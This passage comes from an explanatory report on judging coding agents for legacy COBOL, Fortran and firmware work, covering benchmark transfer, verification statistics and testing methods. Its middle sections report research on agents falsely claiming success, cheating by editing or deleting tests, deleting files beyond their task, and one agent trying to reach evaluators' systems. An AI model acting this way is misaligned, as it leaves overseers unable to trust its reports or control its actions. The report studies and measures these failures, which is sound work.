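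None of these scores measures whether the office's programmers could maintain the new Java code. An agent can translate COBOL line by line into Java that works but that Java programmers would find hard to change. Vals AI has reviewers rate the readability and structure of submissions, but only for the command-line programs.

### Small programs and large systems

The programs in these tests are probably much smaller than most of the systems that worry governments and banks. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on moving whole projects to another language, found that the average pass rate fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those above 50,000.

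Larger projects also tend to have more dependencies and more complicated build systems, so length may not be the direct cause of the drop. Newer agents should also do better. But a drop of 76 points is too large to ignore when applying a score from short programs to a million-line system.

Splitting a large system into its separate programs helps with this. Many COBOL systems consist of programs that run one after another and pass files along, so an agent can translate one program at a time. The risk then moves to those files. If the new deduction program writes a record one byte short, it may pass its own tests but break the old program that reads the record next.

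Finding inputs that reach all of the code takes effort even for a single program. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) used agents to search for such inputs in three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines and compared the Java versions with the originals. The outputs matched in every accepted test. In an internal program that resembled production code, the inputs reached 91.90% of the branches, which are the alternative paths at each decision, so the tests would have missed a mistake in the other 8%.

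### Moving Fortran to C++

Fortran programs mostly calculate physical quantities, such as the pressure in a reactor or the wind over a continent, so their errors differ from those in payroll programs. One Legacy-Bench task asks an agent to move a fluid simulation from Fortran to C++ without changing its numerical results. Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents moved Fortran programs to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran. The best models succeeded in 67% of the migrations.

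They conclude that the difficulty of a migration depends on the target language, not the source, since agents know C++ well and can check their work in it. Their results don't quite support this, because moving COBOL to C++ rarely worked, even though the target was the same. Either the source language matters too, or the COBOL tasks were harder.

The order of numbers in memory is a common source of errors when translating Fortran to C++. Fortran stores a table column by column, while C++ programs usually store it row by row. Suppose a Fortran program saves temperatures for six places, with 1, 2 and 3 degrees in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 in the bottom row. The file contains 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. A C++ version that reads the file row by row puts 1, 4 and 2 in the top row and 5, 3 and 6 in the bottom row. Four of the six places have the wrong temperature, but the average is still 3.5 degrees, so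 a test that checks only the average passes.

Comparing every number with the original would catch this mistake, but requiring exact matches would also reject correct translations. Computers round the results of most decimal calculations, so the order of additions matters. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A C++ compiler may order additions differently from a Fortran compiler, so the two programs can give different results without either having a bug.

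Testers therefore accept small differences, and someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. In a weather simulation, tiny rounding differences grow with each step until two correct programs forecast different storms. Testers can compare the first few steps closely, then check quantities that physics requires to stay constant, such as the total mass of air. Choosing those checks requires someone who knows the physics, and the engineers who wrote the original program may have retired.

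## How weak feedback leads agents to report false success

An agent that moved the temperature program to C++ and checked only the average would see the correct 3.5 degrees, stop, and report the job as done. The stuck light sensor and the mruby repair went wrong in much the same way. In each case, an agent wrote code, tested it, fixed whatever the test revealed, and stopped once the test passed.

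In this loop, the agent fixes the errors its check can detect, so the errors left in the finished work are mostly ones the check misses. That is probably why agents treated 97% of their failures on Legacy-Bench as solved, and why a normal-looking serial log helped firmware agents so little.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same pattern in an ERP system, the software a company uses to manage stock, orders and other operations. The system raised an error the agent could fix when it used a wrong field name, but raised none when it broke a company policy. The agent once invented a rule that any damaged LED boards must be stored in a fridge, and the resulting code ran. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The paper suggests that training on programming tasks teaches agents to treat code that runs as a finished job, though this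 is a guess.

### How much accepted work is wrong

Suppose an agent does a job correctly with probability *p*. A check then catches a fraction *c* of its errors and never rejects correct work. The check accepts all the correct work, *p*, and the errors it misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Therefore

share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 jobs by an agent that is right 80% of the time.

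| Errors the check catches | Correct jobs accepted | Wrong jobs accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 65% | 800 | 70 | 8.0% |
| 3% | 800 | 194 | 19.5% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, but a user has much less reason to trust its finished work in the last one. To get back to 1.2% with the 65% check, the agent would have to be right 96.6% of the time. Real checks can be much weaker. On PatchBench, rerunning the original crashing input caught an average of only about 31% of wrong repairs across the 11 agents.

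The formula covers a single attempt, but agents usually try again after a rejection. If their repairs are as likely to be right as their first attempts, the share of finished jobs that are wrong stays at 8.0% with the 65% check. But rejected jobs are often harder, so repairs may be right less often. If only half of the repairs are right and the agent keeps trying until the check passes, 104 of the 1,000 finished jobs (10.4%) will be wrong.

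### What agents catch in their own work

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well agents notice their own mistakes in Python. It gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 projects. The agent started a new conversation for each request and built on the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, but the agent never saw the results.

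On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing. A gap this large is unsurprising, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents got through about 40% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, and they finished others with every test passing by repairing their earlier failures.

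More worryingly, after an agent made a mistake it didn't notice, its failure rate on the next request rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Part of the rise occurred because harder requests tend to follow one another. But agents failed 9 to 19 points less often on the same requests when they started from the developers' own code. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, yet agents submitted their work once those tests passed.

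Asking a second agent to review the work didn't help much. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, while the formula above assumes that reviewers never reject correct code. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 65% of errors but also rejects half of the correct work, which would make it about as good as any model in the study at telling correct work from wrong. Of the 1,000 jobs in the table, it would accept 400 correct ones and 70 wrong ones, so 14.9% of the accepted work would be wrong, instead of the 8.0% the formula gives.

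Information from outside was more useful. When an agent was told after each failed request that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejections with no details, but a payroll office that has no tests can't give an agent that information.

The agents' own checks would probably catch fewer faults in C or COBOL, where more faults produce no error message, but a Python benchmark can't confirm that. Tests also miss faults in Python. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found 170 patches with security flaws among 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired Python code, and all 170 had passed the available functional checks. In one, the agent had to stop outsiders from running their own commands through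 a program. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current agents should produce such patches less often.

### Honest mistakes, false claims and cheating

In the earlier payroll example, a Java translation ignored the sign on a deduction and charged an employee $40 instead of refunding it. An agent delivering that program might test only ordinary deductions and accurately report that those tests passed, which is an honest mistake. It might say that refunds work without having tried one, which is a false claim. Or it might see a refund test fail and cheat by deleting the test or adding a special case that returns −$40 for that one employee.

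A better test fixes the honest mistake, but it does less to prevent cheating if the agent can edit the test. When the agent hides an error by editing the test, *c* falls to zero for that error, however good the original test was.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Most of the other reports may still describe faulty code, because a report can accurately say that code passed its tests when the tests were too weak to catch the faults.

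The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Agents had overstated their success in 69% of these and misreported which actions they had taken in only 4%. In many of the overstated cases, the agent had done real work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The sample includes only false claims that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents those that are harder to notice.

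How soon users notice a false report of success depends on the software. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes a case in which an agent reviewed its work and declared all ten tasks complete. The user tried the feature and immediately got a database error about a missing column. A wrong deduction in a payroll file produces no such error, so users may notice it later.

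Models are much better at detecting false claims than wrong code. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with its records. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the same model found 60%. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's review test had the harder job of judging whether the code itself was right. This kind of detector could show a pump maker that an agent never tested a sensor failure, but not that a test it ran was the wrong one.

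### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

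Two other sets of results come from cybersecurity tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts any attempt to do something forbidden or outside the task's scope as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates for two of the models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit for the security company Dreadnode, covers 1,518 runs by 22 models.

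| Test | What it counts | Result | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Ordinary tasks; the tracker's summary lists no languages |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% | Cybersecurity |
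| Kouremetis | Successful runs that involved cheating | 37.1% across all models | 23 cybersecurity tasks |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because they count different things. Kouremetis divides by successful runs only, which raises the figure if cheating helps agents succeed. He also notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Measured rates evidently depend a lot on the tasks and on how hard the auditors look. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by planting known loopholes in command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

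In Gray Swan's row, the gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between neighboring models may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private ones to AI developers.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but isn't enough. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some instructions. Asking agents about it afterward is also unreliable. AISI found that models often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The agents' written reasoning doesn't always show the cheating either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, but AISI often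 found no reasoning about the cheating.

Users also report that agents misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A model labeled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the sessions that went well, so these percentages aren't failure rates. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted database than an altered test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection, describes 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

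InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. The survey found that agents had moved the main bottleneck in software development from writing code to debugging and understanding it. This is plausible, but Undo has a commercial interest in the result.

### Does good conduct carry over to unfamiliar software?

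None of these figures compares how the same agent behaves in Python and in COBOL or firmware, so they don't show whether good conduct carries over to less-tested software.

An agent that is worse at COBOL may still be just as honest about its work. It doesn't need to know the language to say truthfully that it never tested a refund. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and suggests that training methods matter more than raw capability. Private code also removes one way to cheat, because a bank's COBOL program usually has no published answer to find. NIST counts using a published answer on a test task as "solution contamination", its term for solving the task with information the agent was not supposed to have.

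But an agent with unchanged habits could cheat more often in an unfamiliar language, because it would get stuck more often. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of the runs in which it gets stuck, and never otherwise. If it gets stuck on 10% of Python jobs and 50% of COBOL jobs, it will cheat on 0.5% of the Python jobs and 2.5% of the COBOL jobs. AISI describes an extreme case in which a setup mistake made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. An agent that needs a licensed compiler or a circuit board it doesn't have also faces an impossible task, though it might not react the same way.

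Cheating can also carry over from one agent's work to another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A team that accepts any work passing a thin set of tests is in effect telling its agents that passing those tests is enough.

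Invented packages and destructive commands may vary more between languages than honesty does, because each language's tools respond differently to mistakes. If an agent writing Python invents a package name, the installation usually fails at once and the agent can correct it, unless an attacker has registered the name and put malicious code there. A COBOL program can call another program by a name stored in a variable, so an invented name may compile and fail only when that line runs, perhaps at the end of the year. Mistaken commands also differ in how much damage they do. A developer can usually restore a deleted source file from the project's history, but some microcontrollers have settings that can be written only once, and a wrong value there can ruin the chip.

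### Agents that know when to ask

An agent that recognizes its limits could make up for a weak check. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the jobs it rates as 90% certain are correct. A calibrated agent can abstain from doubtful jobs and hand them to a person. In the earlier example with the 65% check, 70 wrong jobs got through. If the agent handed half of those to a person and none of the correct ones, the share of accepted work that is wrong would fall from 8.0% to 4.2%.

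This works only if the agent doubts the jobs where the check is wrong, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The models Cuadron and Gupta tested could barely tell correct code from wrong code, even in Python. But the models were asked for a verdict rather than a level of confidence, so the test doesn't show whether they were less sure when they were wrong.

An agent should recognize a wholly unfamiliar field more easily than a single wrong answer, because it can tell at the start that it has no compiler or has rarely seen the language. But in Li and colleagues' firmware tests, notes on Zephyr that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from memory made the results worse, which suggests that the model didn't recognize which parts of its knowledge were unreliable.

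Most coding benchmarks can't show whether an agent would have asked for help, because they give it nobody to ask. They also score an admission of failure as zero. If developers train models on tasks graded this way, a guess that might pass will score higher on average than a request for help.

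## When a score supports a claim about other software

A payroll office will rarely find a score for an agent on programs like its own, so it has to decide how much a score on other tasks applies. Part of that decision is arithmetic, because a benchmark score is an average over the kinds of software in the benchmark.

### A score as a weighted average

Call each kind of software a domain, *d*. If *w*(*d*) is the domain's share of the benchmark's tasks and *r*(*d*) is the agent's resolve rate on them, the overall score is

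*S* = Σ *w*(*d*) × *r*(*d*),

where Σ means adding up the products for all the domains.

Suppose a company's codebase is 20% Python, 50% C firmware and 30% COBOL, and its agent jobs are split in the same proportions. The company finds a benchmark of 100 tasks with a different mix of languages. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Domain | Share of benchmark | Share of company's jobs | Resolve rate |
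|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| C firmware | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| COBOL | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The benchmark score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 79%. With the company's weights, the same rates give 0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 60%. The weights should be shares of jobs rather than of lines of code, because a large COBOL program that changes once a year produces few jobs.

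The adjusted score is less certain than the original. If we treat the tasks in each domain as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for the original score and 14 for the adjusted one. The adjusted margin is wider because firmware and COBOL make up 80% of the company's work, but only 30 of the 100 benchmark tasks cover them.

If the benchmark had no COBOL tasks, changing the weights wouldn't help. Python and firmware would contribute 48 points, so the company's overall rate could be anywhere from 48% to 78%, depending on how well the agent handles COBOL. The company could leave COBOL out and average the other two, which gives 69%, but that assumes the agent's success rate on COBOL equals that average. If the benchmark had no firmware tasks either, the range would be 18% to 98%.

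The company can still calculate how well the agent would need to do on the COBOL jobs. For an overall rate of 70%, the agent must resolve at least 73% of them ((70 − 48) ÷ 0.3). Someone who knows the programs may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

### What a 96.6% total leaves open

Many published scores don't include the rate for each domain. The total then limits what those rates could be, but only loosely, even when it is near the maximum.

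Claude Fable 5.2 scored 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, averaged over five trials, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that tracks published scores. The model failed about ten of the 300 tasks per trial, so its success rate could be as low as 67% in C or 17% in C++. The two languages together have 42 tasks, and the model's combined rate in them could range from 76%, if all the failures were there, to 100%, if none were.

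The weighted average gives the same result directly. The lowest rate a domain can have is

1 − (1 − *S*) / *w*(*d*),

or zero if this is negative. Here it is 1 − 0.034 / 0.14 = 0.76. The limit becomes much weaker as the total falls.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Average failures per trial of 300 tasks | Lowest possible rate in C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 96.6% | 10.2 | 76% |
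| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 31.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 81.0% | 57 | 0% |

A model could score as high as 86% overall without resolving any C or C++ tasks, though such a model is very unlikely.

A published breakdown by language would narrow the range for Fable 5.2, but LLM Reference lists only the total. SWE-bench's post introducing the benchmark has a breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. That model resolved 12 of the 42 C and C++ tasks (29%), its lowest rate in any language group, and 25 of the 43 Rust tasks (58%), its highest. C and C++ accounted for 17% of its failures. If they also accounted for 17% of Fable 5.2's failures, Fable 5.2's rate in C and C++ would be about 96%.

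That is a reasonable guess, but the tasks that a much stronger model still fails may be of a different kind. Some may have faulty tests. Results for each task would show whether the guess is right. A public table for *Multi-SWE-bench*, hosted at Stanford, has such results for 82 agents and 2,078 tasks, although two-thirds of its cells are empty and many of the agents use old models.

### How many successes are enough

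If a breakdown showed that an agent had resolved all 12 of the C++ tasks, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be well above zero. An agent that fails a fraction *f* of all such tasks has a (1 − *f*)¹² chance of resolving all 12, which is 5% when *f* = 22%. Twelve successes therefore rule out failure rates above 22% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

After *n* successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

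| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore requires 299 tasks without a failure, almost all of SWE-bench Multilingual. If the agent fails once, the test requires 473 tasks.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. That is doubtful here, because 11 of the 12 C++ tasks come from one project, the text-formatting library fmt. An agent that understands fmt may do well on all 11. If tasks from the same project always succeeded or failed together, the 12 tasks would amount to only two independent results, and two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. The real limit is between 22% and 78%.

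Results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that scores depend on the project. Among the PHP tasks, it resolved 9 of 13 from Laravel, a web framework, and 2 of 10 from Carbon, a library for dates. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but a single PHP score would have been a poor guide to the model's performance on either project.

Repeated trials don't solve this problem. If the agent succeeded in all five attempts at each of the 12 tasks, and the 60 successes were independent, the limit would fall to 4.9%. But the attempts would still cover the same 12 tasks, so they would show how reliably the agent solves those tasks and provide little evidence about other C++ work.

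The tasks must also represent the work in question. According to SWE-bench's post, about 30% of the candidate repositories dropped out because they couldn't be built locally or took too long to build or test. Half of the reference patches change ten lines or fewer. A perfect score would therefore mostly be evidence about small fixes in projects that are easy to build, however many tasks there were.

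### The case for a general ability

These limits may be too cautious because they leave out everything else known about the agent. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as people do with school exams. If most of their scores depend on a general ability, a strong result in tested domains is some evidence about performance in untested ones.

It is well established that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on the same 12 benchmarks, which range from academic questions to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

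Other studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies in which the average correlations were 0.56 and 0.73. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well.

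Some of this correlation arises because developers improve their data and training methods every year, so a 2026 model beats a 2024 model at nearly everything. That progress is real, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

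A single number also misses some differences between skills. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted slightly better than one with simple linear methods, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness," in which models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. If a model's coding ability can differ this way from its mathematical ability, its ability to write firmware could perhaps differ from its ability to write web code.

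### METR's comparison across domains

Another approach is to compare the same models' performance across domains. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. The self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

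The similar growth rates support the idea of a general ability that improves in many domains at once. But a model's horizons in two domains can be far apart at a given moment. Where METR had only overall scores, it assumed that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a model that completes half of all 100-minute programming tasks would complete only about 3% of 100-minute tasks in a domain where its horizon is 50 times shorter.

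The gap may partly reflect poor tools. METR mentions that 75% of the failures on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor access to the hardware similarly limited some firmware agents.

These horizons date from early 2025. The best models' horizons have grown since then, and the gap may have changed. METR calls the individual results noisy because many of the benchmarks have no measured human completion times. The domains did not include firmware or legacy code. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field.

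Even in programming, a time horizon can depend on few tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models' progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its main set of tasks covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

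### Why correlation doesn't fix the level

A high correlation means that models that do better in one domain tend to do better in another, but it doesn't show how well any of them do in the second domain. The hypothetical scores below show two possible versions of a COBOL benchmark.

| Model | Python | COBOL, version 1 | COBOL, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 10% |
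| C | 90% | 85% | 15% |

The correlation with Python is 1 in both versions, but a bank could use model C in the first and not in the second. Studies of correlation usually discard this difference. Zhu, for example, rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before the analysis.

To predict a level, someone first has to test several models in the new domain and fit a line to their results. The line can give a rough estimate for the next model. If we treat Zhu's 0.79 as an ordinary linear correlation, and scores on the new benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from one other benchmark has a 95% margin of about ±18 points (1.96 × 15 × √(1 − 0.79²)). Combining several benchmarks should narrow the margin.

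Correlations are also weaker among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones a buyer compares. The six agents that scored within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 88 points in esoteric languages, and model rankings on Legacy-Bench changed from one language to another.

Scores near 100% can hide differences between models as well as between languages. Vals AI groups the SWE-bench Verified tasks by how long they would take a person. Five leading models score between 94% and 98% on tasks of up to an hour. All five score 100% on tasks of more than four hours, but there are only three such tasks, and three successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

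Models with equal scores can also have solved different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% in July 2026 on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark of more demanding software work. Each model solved 33 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of the same ones. At least one model solved 55 tasks, which means that 24 were solved by exactly one. A company whose work resembled those 24 tasks might find large differences between models with the same score.

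### When a result carries over

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and external validity is whether its result holds outside the test's setting. A payroll office with a million lines of COBOL needs a benchmark with both. A benchmark that checked only whether programs compile would have poor construct validity as a test of correct pay. One that checked whether pay was correct, but only in 50-line programs, would have poor external validity for that office.

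Which model wins can depend on what counts as success. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model from an earlier round of the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% on the basic solve rate, but Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% on the "tasteful" solve rate, which also takes design quality into account. Both scores are valid, but a team that will maintain the code for ten years probably cares more about the "tasteful" rate.

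Many benchmark builders pay little attention to such questions. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparisons between models.

Statisticians use the term transportability for the problem of carrying a result from one population to another. For coding agents, the reweighted average gives the right answer if four conditions hold:

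- Every kind of job in the new setting also appears in the benchmark.
- Within each kind, the agent succeeds as often in the new setting as in the benchmark.
- The agent is the same, including its scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and budget.
- Success means the same thing in both places.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because jobs in the same language can differ widely. SWE-bench Multilingual's 30 C tasks come from four projects. Redis and Valkey, two closely related databases, supply 16, and jq, a command-line tool for processing data, supplies nine. The other five come from MicroPython, which runs on microcontrollers, but the benchmark tests it in a container on a server. Giving those 30 tasks a weight of 50% would produce a C score for our company, but its C code is firmware, which hardly any of the tasks resemble.

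Whether a project has tests can matter as much as its language. Suppose an agent resolves 80% of C jobs when the project has good tests that it can run and 50% when it doesn't. It will score 80% on a benchmark in which every project has good tests. But if only a tenth of a company's C jobs come with such tests, the agent will resolve 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53% of them. The benchmark results would show this difference only if they were sorted by tests as well as language, and if some tasks had no tests that the agent could see.

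A pump maker would fail the first of the four conditions, but some teams can come close to meeting them all. For example, a team with a well-tested TypeScript project of moderate size could use DeepSWE's TypeScript results if it ran the same model in a similar scaffold. The estimate would be rough, because it would rest on only 35 tasks, but not misleading.

Zhu sets a good example by limiting the study's claims to the leading model configurations that had been run on the professional benchmarks, "and to no wider population." By the same standard, 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual supports a claim about fixing well-described issues in popular, easily built open-source projects with the model at its highest effort setting, but claims about firmware need further evidence.

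### When failures differ in cost

As in the earlier comparison of websites and pumps, an estimate of harm also needs the average cost of a failure in each domain, *L*(*d*). The expected cost per job is then

*H* = Σ *w*(*d*) × (1 − *r*(*d*)) × *L*(*d*).

Suppose our company has to choose between two agents, and a failure costs it $200 in Python, $20,000 in firmware and $1,000 in COBOL. Agent A has the resolve rates from the first example. All the figures are again hypothetical.

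| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Python resolve rate | 90% | 98% |
| Firmware resolve rate | 60% | 55% |
| COBOL resolve rate | 40% | 60% |
| Overall, with the company's weights | 60% | 65% |
| Expected cost of failures per job | $4,184 | $4,621 |

Agent B resolves more of the company's jobs but causes about 10% more expected harm, because it is slightly worse at firmware. Firmware accounts for nearly all the expected harm from either agent, so the company would learn more from a better estimate of each agent's failure rate on firmware than from any number of extra Python tasks.

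*L*(*d*) will be higher where checks are weak, because a faulty pump program may flood a customer's building if it isn't caught on the test bench, where its failure would take up an engineer's afternoon.

Agents also may not make fewer mistakes on more important jobs. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and the success of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Price is only a rough stand-in for harm, and o1 is old, but the result is a reason not to assume that the failures behind a resolve rate are mostly trivial.

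The cost of failure also determines how much testing is enough. If a firmware failure costs $20,000, then after 12 successes in a row the expected cost of failures could still be as high as about $4,400 per firmware job, at 95% confidence. After 299 successes, that limit falls to $200. A fault that causes $10 million in damage once in 10,000 jobs adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every job, but ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take 29,956 successes in a row, about 100 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual.

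## How to test an agent where no benchmark exists

A payroll office can't collect 29,956 successes in a row, but it can learn a lot by testing an agent on 60 of its own past code changes. Its programmers already know the right results, and the model probably never saw the code in training. The office in this section is hypothetical, as are its numbers.

### Stating the claim first

Before running any tests, the office should write down what it hopes to claim from the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from ten governments' AI institutes, recommends this because defining the claim precisely limits what anyone can later read into the results.

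A usable claim might be that one model, in one scaffold, can take a written request and correctly make changes of up to 200 lines to the office's COBOL programs. The claim should also list what the agent may do. In this example, it may read and edit programs, compile them and run jobs on a copy of the data. It may not change the job schedule or send payments, so the test will provide no evidence about either.

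### Turning past changes into tasks

The office lists every change from the past two years and groups the changes by kind of program and by the worst damage a mistake could do. It then draws tasks at random from each group, because programmers would tend to pick tidy ones. It also oversamples the dangerous groups, since otherwise most of the sample would be changes to report layouts.

For each task, an engineer rebuilds the programs, record layouts, compiler and data as they were just before the change. The agent gets the original request, including its vague parts. It must not be able to reach later versions of the code, where it could find the answer. NIST's draft guidance treats internet access as an especially important decision for the same reason (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

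The engineer then writes hidden tests from the request. These tests should fail on the old code and pass on the programmers' own change. They should also pass on a second correct solution that takes a different approach, which guards against tests that depend on details the request never mentioned. A few deliberately broken versions should fail them. The office can add impossible tasks, such as a request that refers to a missing rate table, to see whether the agent admits that it can't finish.

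Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, and its researchers use five runs. They found that agents often coped with broken connections but failed when someone reworded a request, so the office might reword some requests too. Its results could look like this:

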